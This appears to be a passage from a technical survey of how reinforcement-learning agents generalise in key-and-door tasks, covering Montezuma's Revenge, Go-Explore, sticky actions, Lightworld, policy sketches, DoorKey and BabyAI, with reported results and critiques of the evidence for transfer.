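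Moving the starting point backwards from the reward one step at a time greatly reduces the work of learning to reach it. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, and a wrong choice means starting over. A random agent needs on the order of 2^20, or about a million, steps to reach the reward. With the moving start, the agent has only one new choice to learn at each stage, and the total work grows with the square of the number of choices (here 20^2, or 400) instead of exponentially.

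The trained agent scored 74,500. Much of its play matched the recording, but it also collected extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen had not known about. It had therefore learned more than the recorded actions, although it still depended on the recording for its route through the rooms.

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) needs no recording and begins with an exploration phase that uses no neural network. The program shrinks each screen image to 11 by 8 pixels with a few shades of grey, and treats images that then look the same as one place. It keeps an archive of these places, each with a saved game state and the list of actions that led there. It repeatedly picks a place, restores the saved state, takes up to 100 random actions and adds any new places it finds to the archive.

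After 1.2 billion frames, the action lists reached a mean score of 57,439, and 57 of 100 runs had completed the first level. In 51 of those 57 runs, the best list exploited a bug that keeps the explorer in a treasure room where gems keep appearing. The program succeeded in the same way as the MountainCar replay described earlier, but on a far longer task. It found keys and opened doors, but it produced a fixed list of actions, not a policy.

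Ecoffet and colleagues then used Salimans and Chen's method to train a neural network on ten of these lists, leaving out any that used the bug. They also added random disturbances to the game. In another version, they defined a place by the explorer's position, the room, the level and the keys it held. Networks trained on the lists from this version scored 666,474 on average. The best run, without the usual time limit, passed 18 million points and completed 1,441 levels.

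The lists stopped at the end of level 3, so Ecoffet and colleagues count the later levels as evidence of generalisation. They also point out that every later level is nearly identical to level 3, apart from the score display and the timing of some events. The networks therefore had to handle small changes, not new arrangements of keys and doors.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) provides somewhat better evidence of reuse. It tests a later version without restoring saved states, so a policy has to return to each archived place. From there, the agent explores with either random actions or the same policy. The agent averaged 97,728 points, and exploring with the policy found more than four times as many new places as random actions did. Some of what the policy had learned, such as how to get past an obstacle, apparently helped in places it had not yet reached.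 But the policy kept training throughout, so this was not a zero-shot test.

### Sticky actions

Disturbing an agent's timing is a simple way to catch it replaying a list of actions. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) proposed sticky actions in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. At every time step, the game carries out the agent's chosen action with probability 0.75 and repeats the previous action with probability 0.25. If a list changes action 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect without delay is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. A short delay is not always fatal, but once the explorer mistimes a jump, the rest of the list is of little use.

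The demonstration of this effect used a program called the Brute, which stores the action sequences it has tried and follows the best one so far. The table gives average scores on five other Atari games.

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
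| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders until the actions became sticky, while DQN's scores hardly changed.

In Montezuma's Revenge, sticky actions cut the average score of Salimans and Chen's agent from 74,500 to 10,000, and replacing 1% of its actions with random ones cut the score to 8,400. Making the agent wait for up to 30 steps at the start did little harm, so it was probably responding to the screen and not just replaying a list of actions. It could recover from small deviations, but not from many. Go-Explore's networks, which had been trained with disturbances, did much better. Without the extra information about rooms and keys, they averaged 43,763 points with sticky actions and completed the first level in 99.8% of attempts.

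Even so, an agent can pass this test without being able to handle a moved key. On the small grid described earlier, the stored list of seven moves changes direction once, at the key on B1. If the last left move repeats there, the agent bumps into the edge and the list runs out before the agent reaches the goal, so the list fails a quarter of the time. The agent that learned to visit B1 and then the door tries again when a move repeats, and it almost always reaches the goal within twenty moves. If the key is at A3 instead, this agent still goes to B1 and arrives at the door without a key.

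Sticky actions change when the explorer moves, but not where the ladders, skulls and keys are. An agent that still performs well with sticky actions can correct small errors along a familiar route. To test whether it could find its way through a different room, an experimenter has to change the room.

### Changing the room

For *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a version of Montezuma's Revenge with more skulls, more ladders and a different map. Their system uses a language model to write many small programs, each describing one rule of the game, for example that touching a skull kills the player. It combines these programs into a world model, which predicts the result of each action, and a planner uses the model to search for a way to the key. The system receives a list of the objects on the screen instead of the image. It also receives a demonstration of less than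 a minute from the original game, in which the player never gets the key.

The agent took the key in both the original and the altered room with at most 3,000 further steps of play. It carried over knowledge of how the explorer moves and what kills it, which the planner could use to work out a new route. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also trained PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, which scored 0 in both versions even after 20 million steps. PPO never learned to fetch the key in the original room, so its failure in the altered room is not evidence about transfer. The planning agent's score of 100 is only for taking the key, so the experiment does not test whether the agent can get back to the door.

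Ready-made variants now make this kind of test easier to run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) includes variants that start the explorer at a random position, shuffle which item is in which room, or give the explorer every item at the start. Shuffling the items comes close to the moved-key test, and starting with every item would show whether an agent can use a key it did not have to find. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast and easily modified version of the Atari test environment, includes variants that remove the enemies or change how the skulls move.

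### AgentOWL

*Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentOWL, an agent that combines the same approach to world models with learning options. AgentOWL was given 18 goals in Montezuma's Revenge, each of which was to touch a particular object. It learns an option for each goal, and an option can call others that it learned earlier. Its abstract world model skips individual moves and predicts only which goals will hold when an option ends. AgentOWL uses this model to decide which options to try, and relies on it less as the new option improves. If it has no good way to reach a goal, a language model suggests an earlier goal to reach first.

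AgentOWL mastered all 18 goals within a million steps (reaching each in at least half of the last 100 attempts). Three versions of DQN, including one with options but no world model, each mastered only 13, even after 5 million steps. However, AgentOWL received the goals in order of difficulty, arranged by hand. With the goals in random order, it mastered an average of 16.7 after 5 million steps, so the order explains only part of its advantage.

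Piriyakulkij and colleagues then tested what the world model contributes. They kept the model, reset all the options' networks to random weights, and trained AgentOWL only on touching the key. Options for objects on the way to the key regained high success rates, while options for objects elsewhere still performed poorly. AgentOWL therefore reused what it had learned about which goals lead to which, but had to relearn the movements.

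All of this took place in an unchanged game. The researchers left the positions of platforms and ladders out of the input to the networks that choose the moves, because those positions never change. If someone moved a ladder, those networks would have no direct information about it.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues did not have time to run zero-shot tests in Montezuma's Revenge, but they expect results similar to those in the two other domains they tested. The first was Private Eye, another Atari game, where they moved the agent to a new starting point. AgentOWL had already mastered three goals from the usual start, but from the new one it reached them in only 2%, 1% and 26% of attempts. After it learned one new option, which took it from the new start to the usual one, it reached all three every time. This shows that AgentOWL can combine a new option with old ones without retraining them, but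 not that the old options work in unfamiliar places, because the new option returns the agent to a familiar one.

In the other test, which is closer to systematicity as defined earlier, a simulated robot arm had to stack a red block on a green one. Each block could start in four positions, which gives 16 layouts, and the agents trained on 15 of them. On the held-out layout, AgentOWL succeeded in all 100 attempts by combining an option for lifting the red block with one for placing it on the green block. A DQN agent trained on the whole task succeeded in 73% of attempts, compared with 96% on the layouts it had seen. The result favours separate options, but it comes from a single held-out layout, and AgentOWL had lifting as a separate goal while DQN did not.

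AgentOWL still has to be given its goals, which the researchers chose for the Atari games and a language model wrote for a longer series of block-stacking tasks. It also needs a list of the objects in view instead of an image. Wayfarer, the agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026), needs neither. It works from the screen image and learns features that change slowly as it plays, which tend to reflect the region of the game it is in. For each feature, it learns one option that increases the value and another that decreases it, and these options carry it between regions that are hard to reach from each other. Montezuma's Revenge was among the games where Wayfarer improved most on earlier agents. Lintunen and Machado also report that options discovered in one part of an environment work in parts the agent has not seen.

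## Lightworld, policy sketches and skills carried to new rooms

Whether a skill works in a new room depends largely on what it takes as input, as AgentOWL's lack of information about ladders illustrates. In *Building Portable Options*, Konidaris and Barto (2007) proposed defining skills in terms of what an agent senses around itself, and they tested this in Lightworld, a family of key-and-door tasks.

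Lightworld and the work that followed it also differ in who divides a task into steps. Kulkarni and colleagues chose the objects that h-DQN used as sub-goals, and in some later systems a language model labels the sub-goals. The skills in the methods below range from ones the designer names in advance to ones the learner finds in demonstrations.

### Lights instead of coordinates

A Lightworld task is a sequence of rooms, each with a locked door, a lock and sometimes a key. To leave a room, the agent presses the lock and steps through the door. If the room has a key, the lock opens only when the agent is holding the key. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a key or press a lock. It earns 1,000 points for leaving the last room and loses one point for every action.

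The agent receives two descriptions of its situation. The first gives the room number, the agent's coordinates in the room, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Konidaris and Barto call this the problem-space, because it is specific to one task. The second gives readings from twelve light sensors, three on each side of the agent. Keys on the floor shine green, locks blue and open doors red, and a reading rises from 0 at a distance of 20 squares to 1 when the agent is on top of the light. This is the agent-space, and its readings mean the same thing in every task.

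Suppose an agent learns to fetch the key on the small grid described earlier. A skill defined over coordinates, such as "at B3 go left, at B2 go left", is wrong as soon as the key moves to A3. The agent could instead learn a skill defined over the lights, such as "move toward the green light", which works wherever the key is and in a room of any size, partly because Lightworld rooms have no inner walls. In a Labyrinth maze, where the key lies in a side branch, an agent following the light would often walk into a wall.

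The lights also partly replace information about whether the agent holds the key, because a key stops shining once the agent picks it up. If the room has no green light, the lock will open, either because the agent has the key or because the room never had a key.

Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features*, explain that learning the whole Lightworld task from an agent's sensors is possible in principle but impractical. Twelve continuous readings are much harder to learn from than five simple facts, and they do not show which room the agent is in. Their agents therefore used the light sensors to learn only three skills: picking up a key, unlocking a door and going through an open door. The agents used the problem-space to learn when to apply each skill, and had to relearn this in every new lightworld.

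### What carried over in Lightworld

For the transfer experiment, Konidaris and colleagues generated 100 random lightworlds. Each had two to five rooms, which were 5 to 15 squares in width and length, and a third of the rooms had a key. Before each test, the agent practised for 100 episodes in each of up to ten other lightworlds. It then had 70 episodes in the test world, and the researchers counted its actions. They ran 1,000 tests for each amount of practice.

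With no practice, the agent with light-based skills did about as well as one with no skills. After practising in a single lightworld, it performed better at the start of the test than an agent that had to learn coordinate-based skills in the test world. After practising in five, it learned almost as fast as an agent that began with perfect skills for the test world. Agents with both kinds of skill did better still, because a coordinate-based skill is easier to learn from scratch and can fit a particular room exactly.

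Some of the improvement after the first practice world may simply come from meeting more keys. If each room has a key with probability one third and the four possible room counts are equally likely, about 27% of lightworlds contain no key. An agent would therefore often have no chance to learn to fetch a key in its first practice world, but would almost certainly have had that chance after five.

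The experiment is good evidence that a skill such as fetching a key can carry over to rooms with different sizes and key positions. The agent learned the movements for each skill, but it still had to learn the order of the skills in each new world, so the test was not zero-shot. The designers broke the task down for the agent by naming the three events, rewarding each skill for reaching its own event, and choosing sensors that respond only to keys, locks and doors.

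In *Option Transfer and SMDP Abstraction with Successor Features*, Han and Tschiatschek (2021) transfer a description of what a skill achieves and work out new movements in each environment. They describe a skill by its successor features, the expected totals of chosen features that it collects, with later ones counting for less. In a new set of rooms, their program searches for a policy with matching totals.

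The faster version of Han and Tschiatschek's method succeeded at finding a key and opening a door in every test with two or three rooms and in 95% of tests with four. An earlier method, which maximises a weighted sum of the features, succeeded in 8% of tests with two rooms and 56% with three. Han and Tschiatschek's method requires information about how actions work in the new environment, or enough exploration to build an approximate map. The designer also has to choose features that every environment shares.

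### Policy sketches

Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, reduce the designer's help to a list of step names. In their crafting game, making planks comes with the sketch "get wood, use toolshed". The agent is not told what these names mean and receives no reward for finishing a step.

Each name has its own sub-policy, a neural network that starts with random weights and is shared by all tasks whose sketches include the name. At every time step, the current sub-policy chooses either a move or a special stop action, which passes control to the next sub-policy in the sketch. After a batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts the sub-policy for name b in proportion to

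∇ log π_b(a | s) × (q − c_τ(s))

Here π_b(a | s) is the probability that the sub-policy chooses action a in state s, q is the discounted reward that followed, and c_τ(s) is the reward expected from that state in task τ. The action becomes more likely if q is greater than c_τ(s) and less likely if q is smaller.

Each task has its own critic, which estimates c_τ(s). Separate critics are necessary because "get wood" may come just before the reward in one task and long before it in another, so the same state can have different expected rewards. With a constant in place of the critic, the agent reached less than half the performance of the full system after 3 million episodes.

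Sharing sub-policies across tasks gives their names meaning. The sketch for making sticks is "get wood, use workbench". If the "get wood" sub-policy also went on to the toolshed, the agent might still make planks, but it would waste time when making sticks. Training on both tasks therefore favours a sub-policy that gets the wood and then stops. A step whose name appears in only one task lacks this constraint and could end almost anywhere.

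Training begins with the shortest sketches. Once the average reward on every current task passes 0.8 out of a possible 1, the algorithm adds tasks with one more step. It also trains the agent most on the tasks where it does worst.

### Sketches in a key-and-door maze

Andreas and colleagues also tested sketches in a maze closely modelled on Lightworld. Neighbouring rooms may have an open door, a locked door or no door between them, and the rooms vary in size. Sensors on each side of the agent measure the distance to keys, closed doors and open doors. Each of the ten tasks has a goal room at a fixed position relative to the start.

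The maze sketches list only directions, such as "left, up, right", with no step for fetching a key. If the door on the left is locked, the "left" sub-policy has to find the key, return and go through the door, all as part of that one step. The designer therefore supplied the route through the rooms, but the agent had to discover what keys are for. Because each direction has a separate network, the agent may have had to learn to fetch keys four times.

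In the maze, the agent with shared sub-policies learned faster and earned substantially more reward than an agent with a separate network for each task or one with a single network that received the sketch as input. This was multitask learning on all ten tasks, so the result shows that sharing steps helps an agent learn tasks with locked doors, but not that the agent can follow a new sequence of directions. The ten sketches include only five of the 16 possible pairs of directions as complete tasks, which left 11 pairs for such a test.

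Andreas and colleagues tested agents on new tasks only in the crafting game, which has no keys. The table gives average rewards, with a maximum of 1.

| Agent | Multitask learning | Zero-shot, with a new sketch | Adaptation, without a sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 0.44 | not applicable | below 0.1 |
| One network for all tasks | 0.49 | below 0.1 | not applicable |
| Shared sub-policies | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

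For the zero-shot test, the researchers held two four-step tasks out of training, then gave the agent their sketches and ran the sub-policies in the order listed. One of the tasks, making an axe, was not really a new combination, because its sketch is identical to the first four steps of the sketch for getting a gem, which stayed in the training set.

The other task, making a bed, is a better test of systematicity. Its sketch is "get wood, use toolshed, get grass, use workbench", and no training task goes from the toolshed to the grass or from the grass to the workbench. If 0.77 is the plain average of the two tasks, the agent scored at least 0.54 on the bed, which would still be far above the single network's score.

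In the adaptation test, the agent had no sketch and learned by reinforcement learning which sub-policy to use next. Eight names give 4,096 four-step sequences, few enough to search by trial and error, whereas an agent choosing single moves would face far more. The designer supplied the names and the training sketches, but the agent found the order for the new task itself.

Even this little help from the designer seems to matter. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that sketches helped learning more than methods that discover options without supervision did.

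### Lightworld without the light sensors

Vereecken, Dickens and Russo returned to Lightworld in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reports research they completed in 2021. They replaced the light sensors with predictions of the outcomes of the agent's actions. The predictions list the outcomes at each step of every possible sequence of a few actions. In Lightworld, these outcomes are changes in the agent's room, its keys, the state of the door and whether it has reached the goal. A skill treats situations in two different rooms as identical if the same actions would have the same outcomes in both.

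On the small grid, an agent at B3 without the key would pick it up by going left twice, but going right twice would not open the door. Once the agent has the key, going right twice opens the door. These predictions therefore indicate whether the agent has the key, without a separate signal.

The predictions cover only a few moves, however. At B1, just after taking the key, the agent is four moves from opening the door. If the predictions cover three moves, they contain no outcomes, and a skill that relies on them has no basis for choosing a direction. Covering more moves quickly makes the description larger, because six actions form 216 sequences of three but 1,296 sequences of four. In a crafting game without keys, Vereecken and colleagues got the best results with three-step predictions. Four-step predictions did worse, probably because the larger description needs more demonstrations.

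Vereecken and colleagues do not specify the skills in advance either. An agent first learns to solve a set of training tasks without options. A program then looks for a small set of options that makes the agent's trajectories most likely, assuming a single agent had used those options in every task. The researchers choose only the number of options, and four worked best in Lightworld.

Skills found this way need not match the steps a person would name. In the crafting game, the options specialised in different parts of the task, but Vereecken and colleagues got quite different options when they repeated the search from different random starting points. Many sets of options can fit the same demonstrations equally well.

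The Lightworld experiment again used 100 generated tasks with two to five rooms. The same method discovered options from the original light sensors and from the predictions, so the experiment mainly compared the two descriptions. Neither kind of option helped in two-room tasks. Both became more useful as the number of rooms grew, and the options based on predictions did better. With five rooms, only the agent using those options earned a positive average return.

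In another test, options learned only from two-room tasks were almost as useful in tasks with three to five rooms as options learned from tasks of that length. This is encouraging for productivity, since the skills did not depend on the number of rooms. But the agent learned by trial and error when to use them in each test task, so the result does not show that an agent trained on two rooms would know what to do in a third without more training.

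The designer does less here than in the original Lightworld, but Vereecken and colleagues still decided that changes in keys and doors were worth predicting, and they used an oracle that predicted them perfectly. Without the oracle, an agent would have to learn to make these predictions itself, which they leave to future work.

### Internal reinforcement learning

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) looks for skills inside a network that has learned only to predict actions. In its tasks, the sub-goals are coloured locations that an agent must visit in a set order while avoiding randomly placed walls and ignoring other colours. The tasks have no keys or locked doors, so the agent can visit the colours in any order, but it is rewarded only if it completes the whole sequence correctly.

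The task has two versions, a grid world and a simulation of a four-legged robot called the ant, whose joints the agent controls directly. Kobayashi and colleagues first trained sequence models on recordings of expert agents. The recordings contained observations and actions but no rewards or sub-goal labels. The models learned to predict the next action and, as an additional objective, the next observation.

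Although nobody had labelled the sub-goals, the grid-world model came to represent them. A simple linear classifier could read the expert's current sub-goal from the model's internal activations, and it became more accurate as the model saw more of the expert's behaviour. To find out whether these activations could also steer the agent, the researchers added a controller that changes them at one layer:

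e ← e + Ue

Here e is the list of activations and U is a matrix. They trained a separate matrix for each sub-goal, this time using the correct labels, and left the sequence model unchanged. They then switched the matrices on in the right order for tasks with longer sequences and with orders not seen in training. The agent's success rate on these tasks was high, especially when the controller acted near the middle of the network.

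This resembles the zero-shot test of policy sketches. The researchers supplied the step labels and their order, and the agent combined familiar steps in an unfamiliar way without further training. Because the test tasks had both new orders and longer sequences, the test covers systematicity and productivity but cannot separate them.

### Finding the steps without labels

To do without the labels, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a second network, the metacontroller, to generate the matrices itself. It represents each matrix by a short code z, and a switch β between 0 and 1 decides when to change it:

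z_t = β_t × (newly proposed code) + (1 − β_t) × z_(t−1)

If β is near 0, the agent keeps the previous code and continues with the same step, and if β is near 1, the new code takes over. During this stage, the metacontroller receives each whole recording, including later events, and learns to generate codes that help the sequence model predict the expert's actions. It learned to keep β near 0 most of the time and raise it sharply toward 1 when the expert moved on to a new sub-goal, even though nothing in the training objective explicitly rewarded rare switching.

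Kobayashi and colleagues call the last stage internal RL. They replace the part of the metacontroller that looks ahead with a policy that sees only the past, then train this policy by RL to choose codes while the rest of the system stays fixed. The policy makes a new choice only when the switch moves to a new step, so it makes far fewer decisions than an agent that chooses every movement. Its choices also lead the agent to whole sub-goals, so the agent is much more likely to complete a sequence by chance.

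Internal RL reached a high success rate on the new, longer sequences in both the grid world and the ant task. The comparison covered 30 runs, with three metacontrollers for each of ten sequence models. The alternatives included CompILE (an earlier method for finding steps in unlabelled demonstrations) and standard RL fine-tuning of the sequence model. None of them learned the tasks within a million episodes.

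Fine-tuning failed because of poor exploration. When the sequence model sampled its actions one at a time, it completed a test task about once in a million attempts, far too rarely to learn from. This failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the model could have learned the tasks from more frequent rewards.

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a version that had to choose a new code at every moment, and its results show why it matters that each step lasts for some time. Its success rate started high compared with the other alternatives but did not improve. Exploration was less of a problem for this version, but credit assignment was harder because it made many more choices.

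As in the adaptation test for policy sketches, the agent learned the order of steps for new tasks by RL, but it also found the steps themselves, without names or labels from the designer. It still depended on recordings of experts who moved from one sub-goal to the next, in environments that the researchers had built from such sub-goals. When the researchers trained the sequence model and the metacontroller together instead of one after the other, the switch usually changed only once, at the start of a recording, and success in internal RL stayed close to zero.

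## DoorKey and BabyAI, small grid worlds with random layouts

DoorKey is a key-and-door task in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds that run at thousands of steps per second on a laptop. Unlike Montezuma's Revenge, which always starts in the same state, DoorKey draws a new layout for every episode, so an agent cannot solve it with one stored route. BabyAI uses the same kind of grid and adds written instructions, some of which leave out necessary steps such as finding a key.

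In DoorKey, a wall with a locked door divides the grid into two rooms. The agent and the key start in one room, and the goal is in a corner of the other. The agent sees a patch of seven by seven squares in front of it. Three numbers describe each square: the type of object on it, the object's colour and, for a door, whether it is open, closed or locked. The agent can turn left or right, move forward, or pick up an object or open a door in front of it. Its only reward is the one described earlier, 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for reaching the goal. The limit is ten steps for every square of the grid, or 250 steps on a 5×5 grid and 2,560 on a 16×16 one.

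### When random layouts run out

Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, tried to collect up to 100 different layouts of DoorKey-5x5 and found that only 48 exist. The grid's size includes the outer walls, so the interior is three squares by three, and the dividing wall fills its middle column. The agent can start on any of the three squares left of the wall, facing any of four directions. The key can be on either of the other two squares, and the door can be in two places in the wall. The goal never moves. This gives 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 layouts.

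If every layout is equally likely, an agent will have seen all 48 after about 214 episodes on average. Diaz trained agents on DoorKey-5x5 for up to 500,000 steps, or at least 2,000 episodes, so they saw each layout about 40 times. This repetition doesn't undermine Diaz's study, which compares ways of scoring agents, but it means that a perfect score on DoorKey-5x5 doesn't show whether an agent can solve layouts it hasn't seen.

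By the same rules, there are 20,400 layouts on an 8×8 grid and about 6.6 million on a 16×16 grid. An agent could still meet most of the 8×8 layouts in a few million steps of training, but most 16×16 layouts will be new to it even if the experimenter holds none out. All the layouts also share some features, such as a goal that is always in the same corner, so an agent can learn to go there without looking for the goal, as in the Labyrinth experiments. Unlike Labyrinth, DoorKey has no separate test set, so an experimenter who wants to test new key positions has to keep some out of training.

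An agent can also play poorly and still have a high success rate. Diaz took a planner that always finds the shortest solution and made twenty versions of it by replacing varying shares of its actions with random ones. All twenty had the same success rate on DoorKey-5x5, so even the version that acted at random 47.5% of the time must have solved every layout within the 150-step limit. Comparing how soon each version took the key, opened the door and reached the goal correctly ranked more than 97% of the pairs of versions.

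### Testing in larger rooms

Testing the agent in a larger room than any it trained in guarantees new layouts. The walks are longer, and the key and the door are more often out of view, so the agent has to search for them and remember what it has found. The number of sub-goals stays the same, so this does not test productivity as defined earlier.

Madan, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, trained agents in a small DoorKey room and tested them in two larger ones without further training. They compared a baseline that used an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with recurrent independent mechanisms (RIMs), which split the network's memory into five modules. At each step, an attention mechanism selects the three modules most relevant to what the agent sees, and only those three change. Their own version, Meta-RIMs, trains the modules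 on short stretches of experience and the attention mechanism on stretches four times as long. The table gives the success rates.

| Test room | LSTM | RIMs | Meta-RIMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Largest | 19% | 2% | 47% |

The modules were meant to hold reusable pieces of knowledge, but RIMs without the two training speeds did worse than the LSTM, so splitting the memory into modules was not enough. Madan and colleagues also found that an LSTM trained at two speeds learned better than an ordinary one, but they do not report how it did in the larger rooms. The gain from 19% to 47% may therefore come from the training method alone or from its combination with modules.

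In the largest room, Meta-RIMs had an average reward of 0.45 and a success rate of 0.47, so successful episodes earned about 0.96 on average. The reward formula implies that the agent used only about 5% of the allowed steps when it succeeded. This suggests that it got stuck in the failed episodes rather than running short of time.

Gumbsch, Butz and Martius (2021), in *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains*, concentrated on memory. The gates that protect an LSTM's memory never close completely, so old information slowly leaks away. Their network, GateL0RD, updates its memory h as follows:

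h_t = h_(t−1) + Λ(s_t) × (proposed memory − h_(t−1)), where Λ(s) = max(0, tanh s)

When s is zero or negative, Λ is exactly zero and the memory doesn't change. Training also penalizes every change to the memory, so the network learns to update it only when something important happens, such as when the agent picks up a key.

Gumbsch and colleagues trained two PPO agents on DoorKey-8x8, one with an LSTM and one with GateL0RD, and tested both on DoorKey-16x16. The agents did about equally well in the small room, but the GateL0RD agent succeeded more often in the large one, which shows better transfer and not just faster learning. Gumbsch and colleagues attribute this to GateL0RD's better memory over long delays. A similar gain in a memory task with no doors to unlock supports this explanation, although the GateL0RD agent may also have been better at searching a large room. GateL0RD also learned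 faster in other MiniGrid tasks.

### Symbolic rules

Two studies from 2026 use the three if-then rules quoted earlier (pick up the key that matches the door, unlock the door, go to the goal) to guide RL agents in larger rooms. In *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026) took the rules from earlier work, in which an agent had learned them on a 5×5 grid with one key, and added them to DQN. Plain DQN explores by taking random actions, but their version gives each action the rules recommend a weight of 0.8 and every other action 0.2. If the rules recommend one of the five actions, the agent picks it half of the time when exploring (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 4 × 0.2)), compared with a fifth of the time in plain DQN. The rules also raise the agent's estimate of the recommended action's value, by an amount that shrinks during training.

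On an 8×8 grid with one key, the rules made little difference. With two or four keys of different colours, agents had to choose the key that matched the door, and the agent with rules earned more than twice the average return of plain DQN. It was also the only agent to earn an acceptable return on a 16×16 grid with one or two keys. With four keys on that grid, every agent did badly.

*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* applies the same rules to PPO, with better results. Its more successful version multiplies the probability of each recommended action by a factor that starts above 1 and falls back to 1 during training. After 100 million steps, this agent was the only one in the comparison to come close to the best possible return on the 16×16 grid with four keys. Since the rules no longer had any influence by then, the network must have learned the behaviour itself.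 Another agent, which received extra rewards for following the rules and completing sub-goals, earned nothing with four keys throughout training.

These gains are in learning speed and final performance, not in performance on held-out layouts. The researchers measured each agent's return in the same kind of room it had trained in, and the PPO study leaves zero-shot tests to future work. The rules carried over unchanged from small rooms to large ones, but this was almost guaranteed because they refer to any key with the same colour as a door, not to a particular key or square. They don't tell the agent how to walk to the key, so each network had to learn that again for each size of room.

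### Mazes and goals generated during training

Other researchers change what the agent trains on. The wall in DoorKey forces every agent to use the key, but in mazes where the walls, key and door are placed at random, the agent can usually ignore the key because it never needs to go through the door. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* describes this problem and trains a second network to build more useful mazes. This network adds each part of a maze only when the agent first sees that part, so it can learn which additions made the maze hard.

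The second network looks for mazes with high regret, which is the reward the best possible policy would earn minus the reward the agent earns. Nobody knows the best policy for each new maze, so the method estimates regret from the agent's predictions of its future reward. Suppose the agent predicts a reward of 0.8 when it sees the goal, then comes to a locked door and predicts only 0.1. The drop of 0.7 suggests that a better policy could have earned much more reward in this maze. A maze that the agent has never solved scores zero, because it may be impossible.

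This approach outperformed earlier ways of generating mazes, and its advantage was greatest in large ones. The problem it addresses also affects testing. If only one random maze in twenty requires the key, an agent that never uses keys could still solve 95% of them. Researchers should therefore report success separately for mazes that require the key.

In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) generates goals instead of mazes. Before the agent sees any test task, it practises reaching states that a separate search policy has found. It attempts each goal several times, and a goal's difficulty is one minus the success rate over the last few attempts. Training concentrates on goals of medium difficulty. The agent is never told what the goal is, so it has to explore and learn from whether it gets a reward.

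The test tasks come from XLand-MiniGrid, which is similar to MiniGrid but faster, with many possible objects and rules. In the harder set, the agent may have to trigger up to two rules before it can reach the goal, much as it must fetch a key before passing a door. Pappalardo held out 100,000 of a million combinations of goal, rules and starting objects. On new tasks, the pre-trained agent did better than agents that learned from scratch, both zero-shot and after a few attempts. This is better evidence of generalisation than the experiments with symbolic rules provide. However, the split only ensures that each full combination is new, so the agent may have seen most pairs of rules and goals in training.

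### BabyAI

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduces 19 levels in which an agent follows instructions in a small subset of English. The agent may have to go to an object, pick it up, open a door or put one object next to another, and the harder levels join these commands with words like "and" and "then". The language allows about 2.48 × 10^19 instructions. The easier levels use a single room, and most of the others use a three-by-three grid of rooms.

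Some doors are locked and open only with a key of the same colour, and an instruction may not mention this. If a ball is behind a locked green door, "go to the ball" also means finding the green key and unlocking the door. The program that produces BabyAI's demonstrations keeps a list of unfinished sub-goals. When it reaches the locked door, it adds "open the door" and then "find the key" to the list, and resumes going to the ball once it has done both. A learner that imitates the program is given its actions but not the list.

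Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated how many demonstrations behavioural cloning needs, and how many episodes PPO needs, to reach 99% success on six of the levels. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) later improved the network and tested it with a few fixed numbers of demonstrations. The last column of the table gives the smallest of these numbers that reached 99% success on average. All figures are in thousands.

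| Level | Demonstrations, original network | Episodes, PPO | Demonstrations, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball, grey distractors | 8–12 | 16–17 | 5 |
| Go to the red ball, any distractors | 50–62 | 261–334 | 5 |
| Go to a named object | 149–193 | 903–1,114 | 50 |
| Pick up an object, described by location | 204–241 | 1,447–1,643 | 500 |
| Put one object next to another | 245–323 | 2,186–2,727 | 100 |
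| Go to a named object, several rooms | 341–409 | 816–1,964 | 100 |

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded from the original figures that current methods are poor at learning tasks with a compositional structure. The results for version 1.1 suggest that part of the problem was how the network received the picture. The original network took in the code numbers for objects and colours directly, as if colour 3 lay between colours 2 and 4. The new one learns a separate list of features for each code, and Hui and colleagues also changed the layers that process the picture. With 10,000 demonstrations, success at going to a named object across several rooms rose from 70.4% to 96.1%, and most of the gain came from the new way of representing the picture. However, success at putting one object next to another fell from 39.1% to 24.9% with 10,000 demonstrations, though it rose from 93.9% to 99.5%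 with 100,000.

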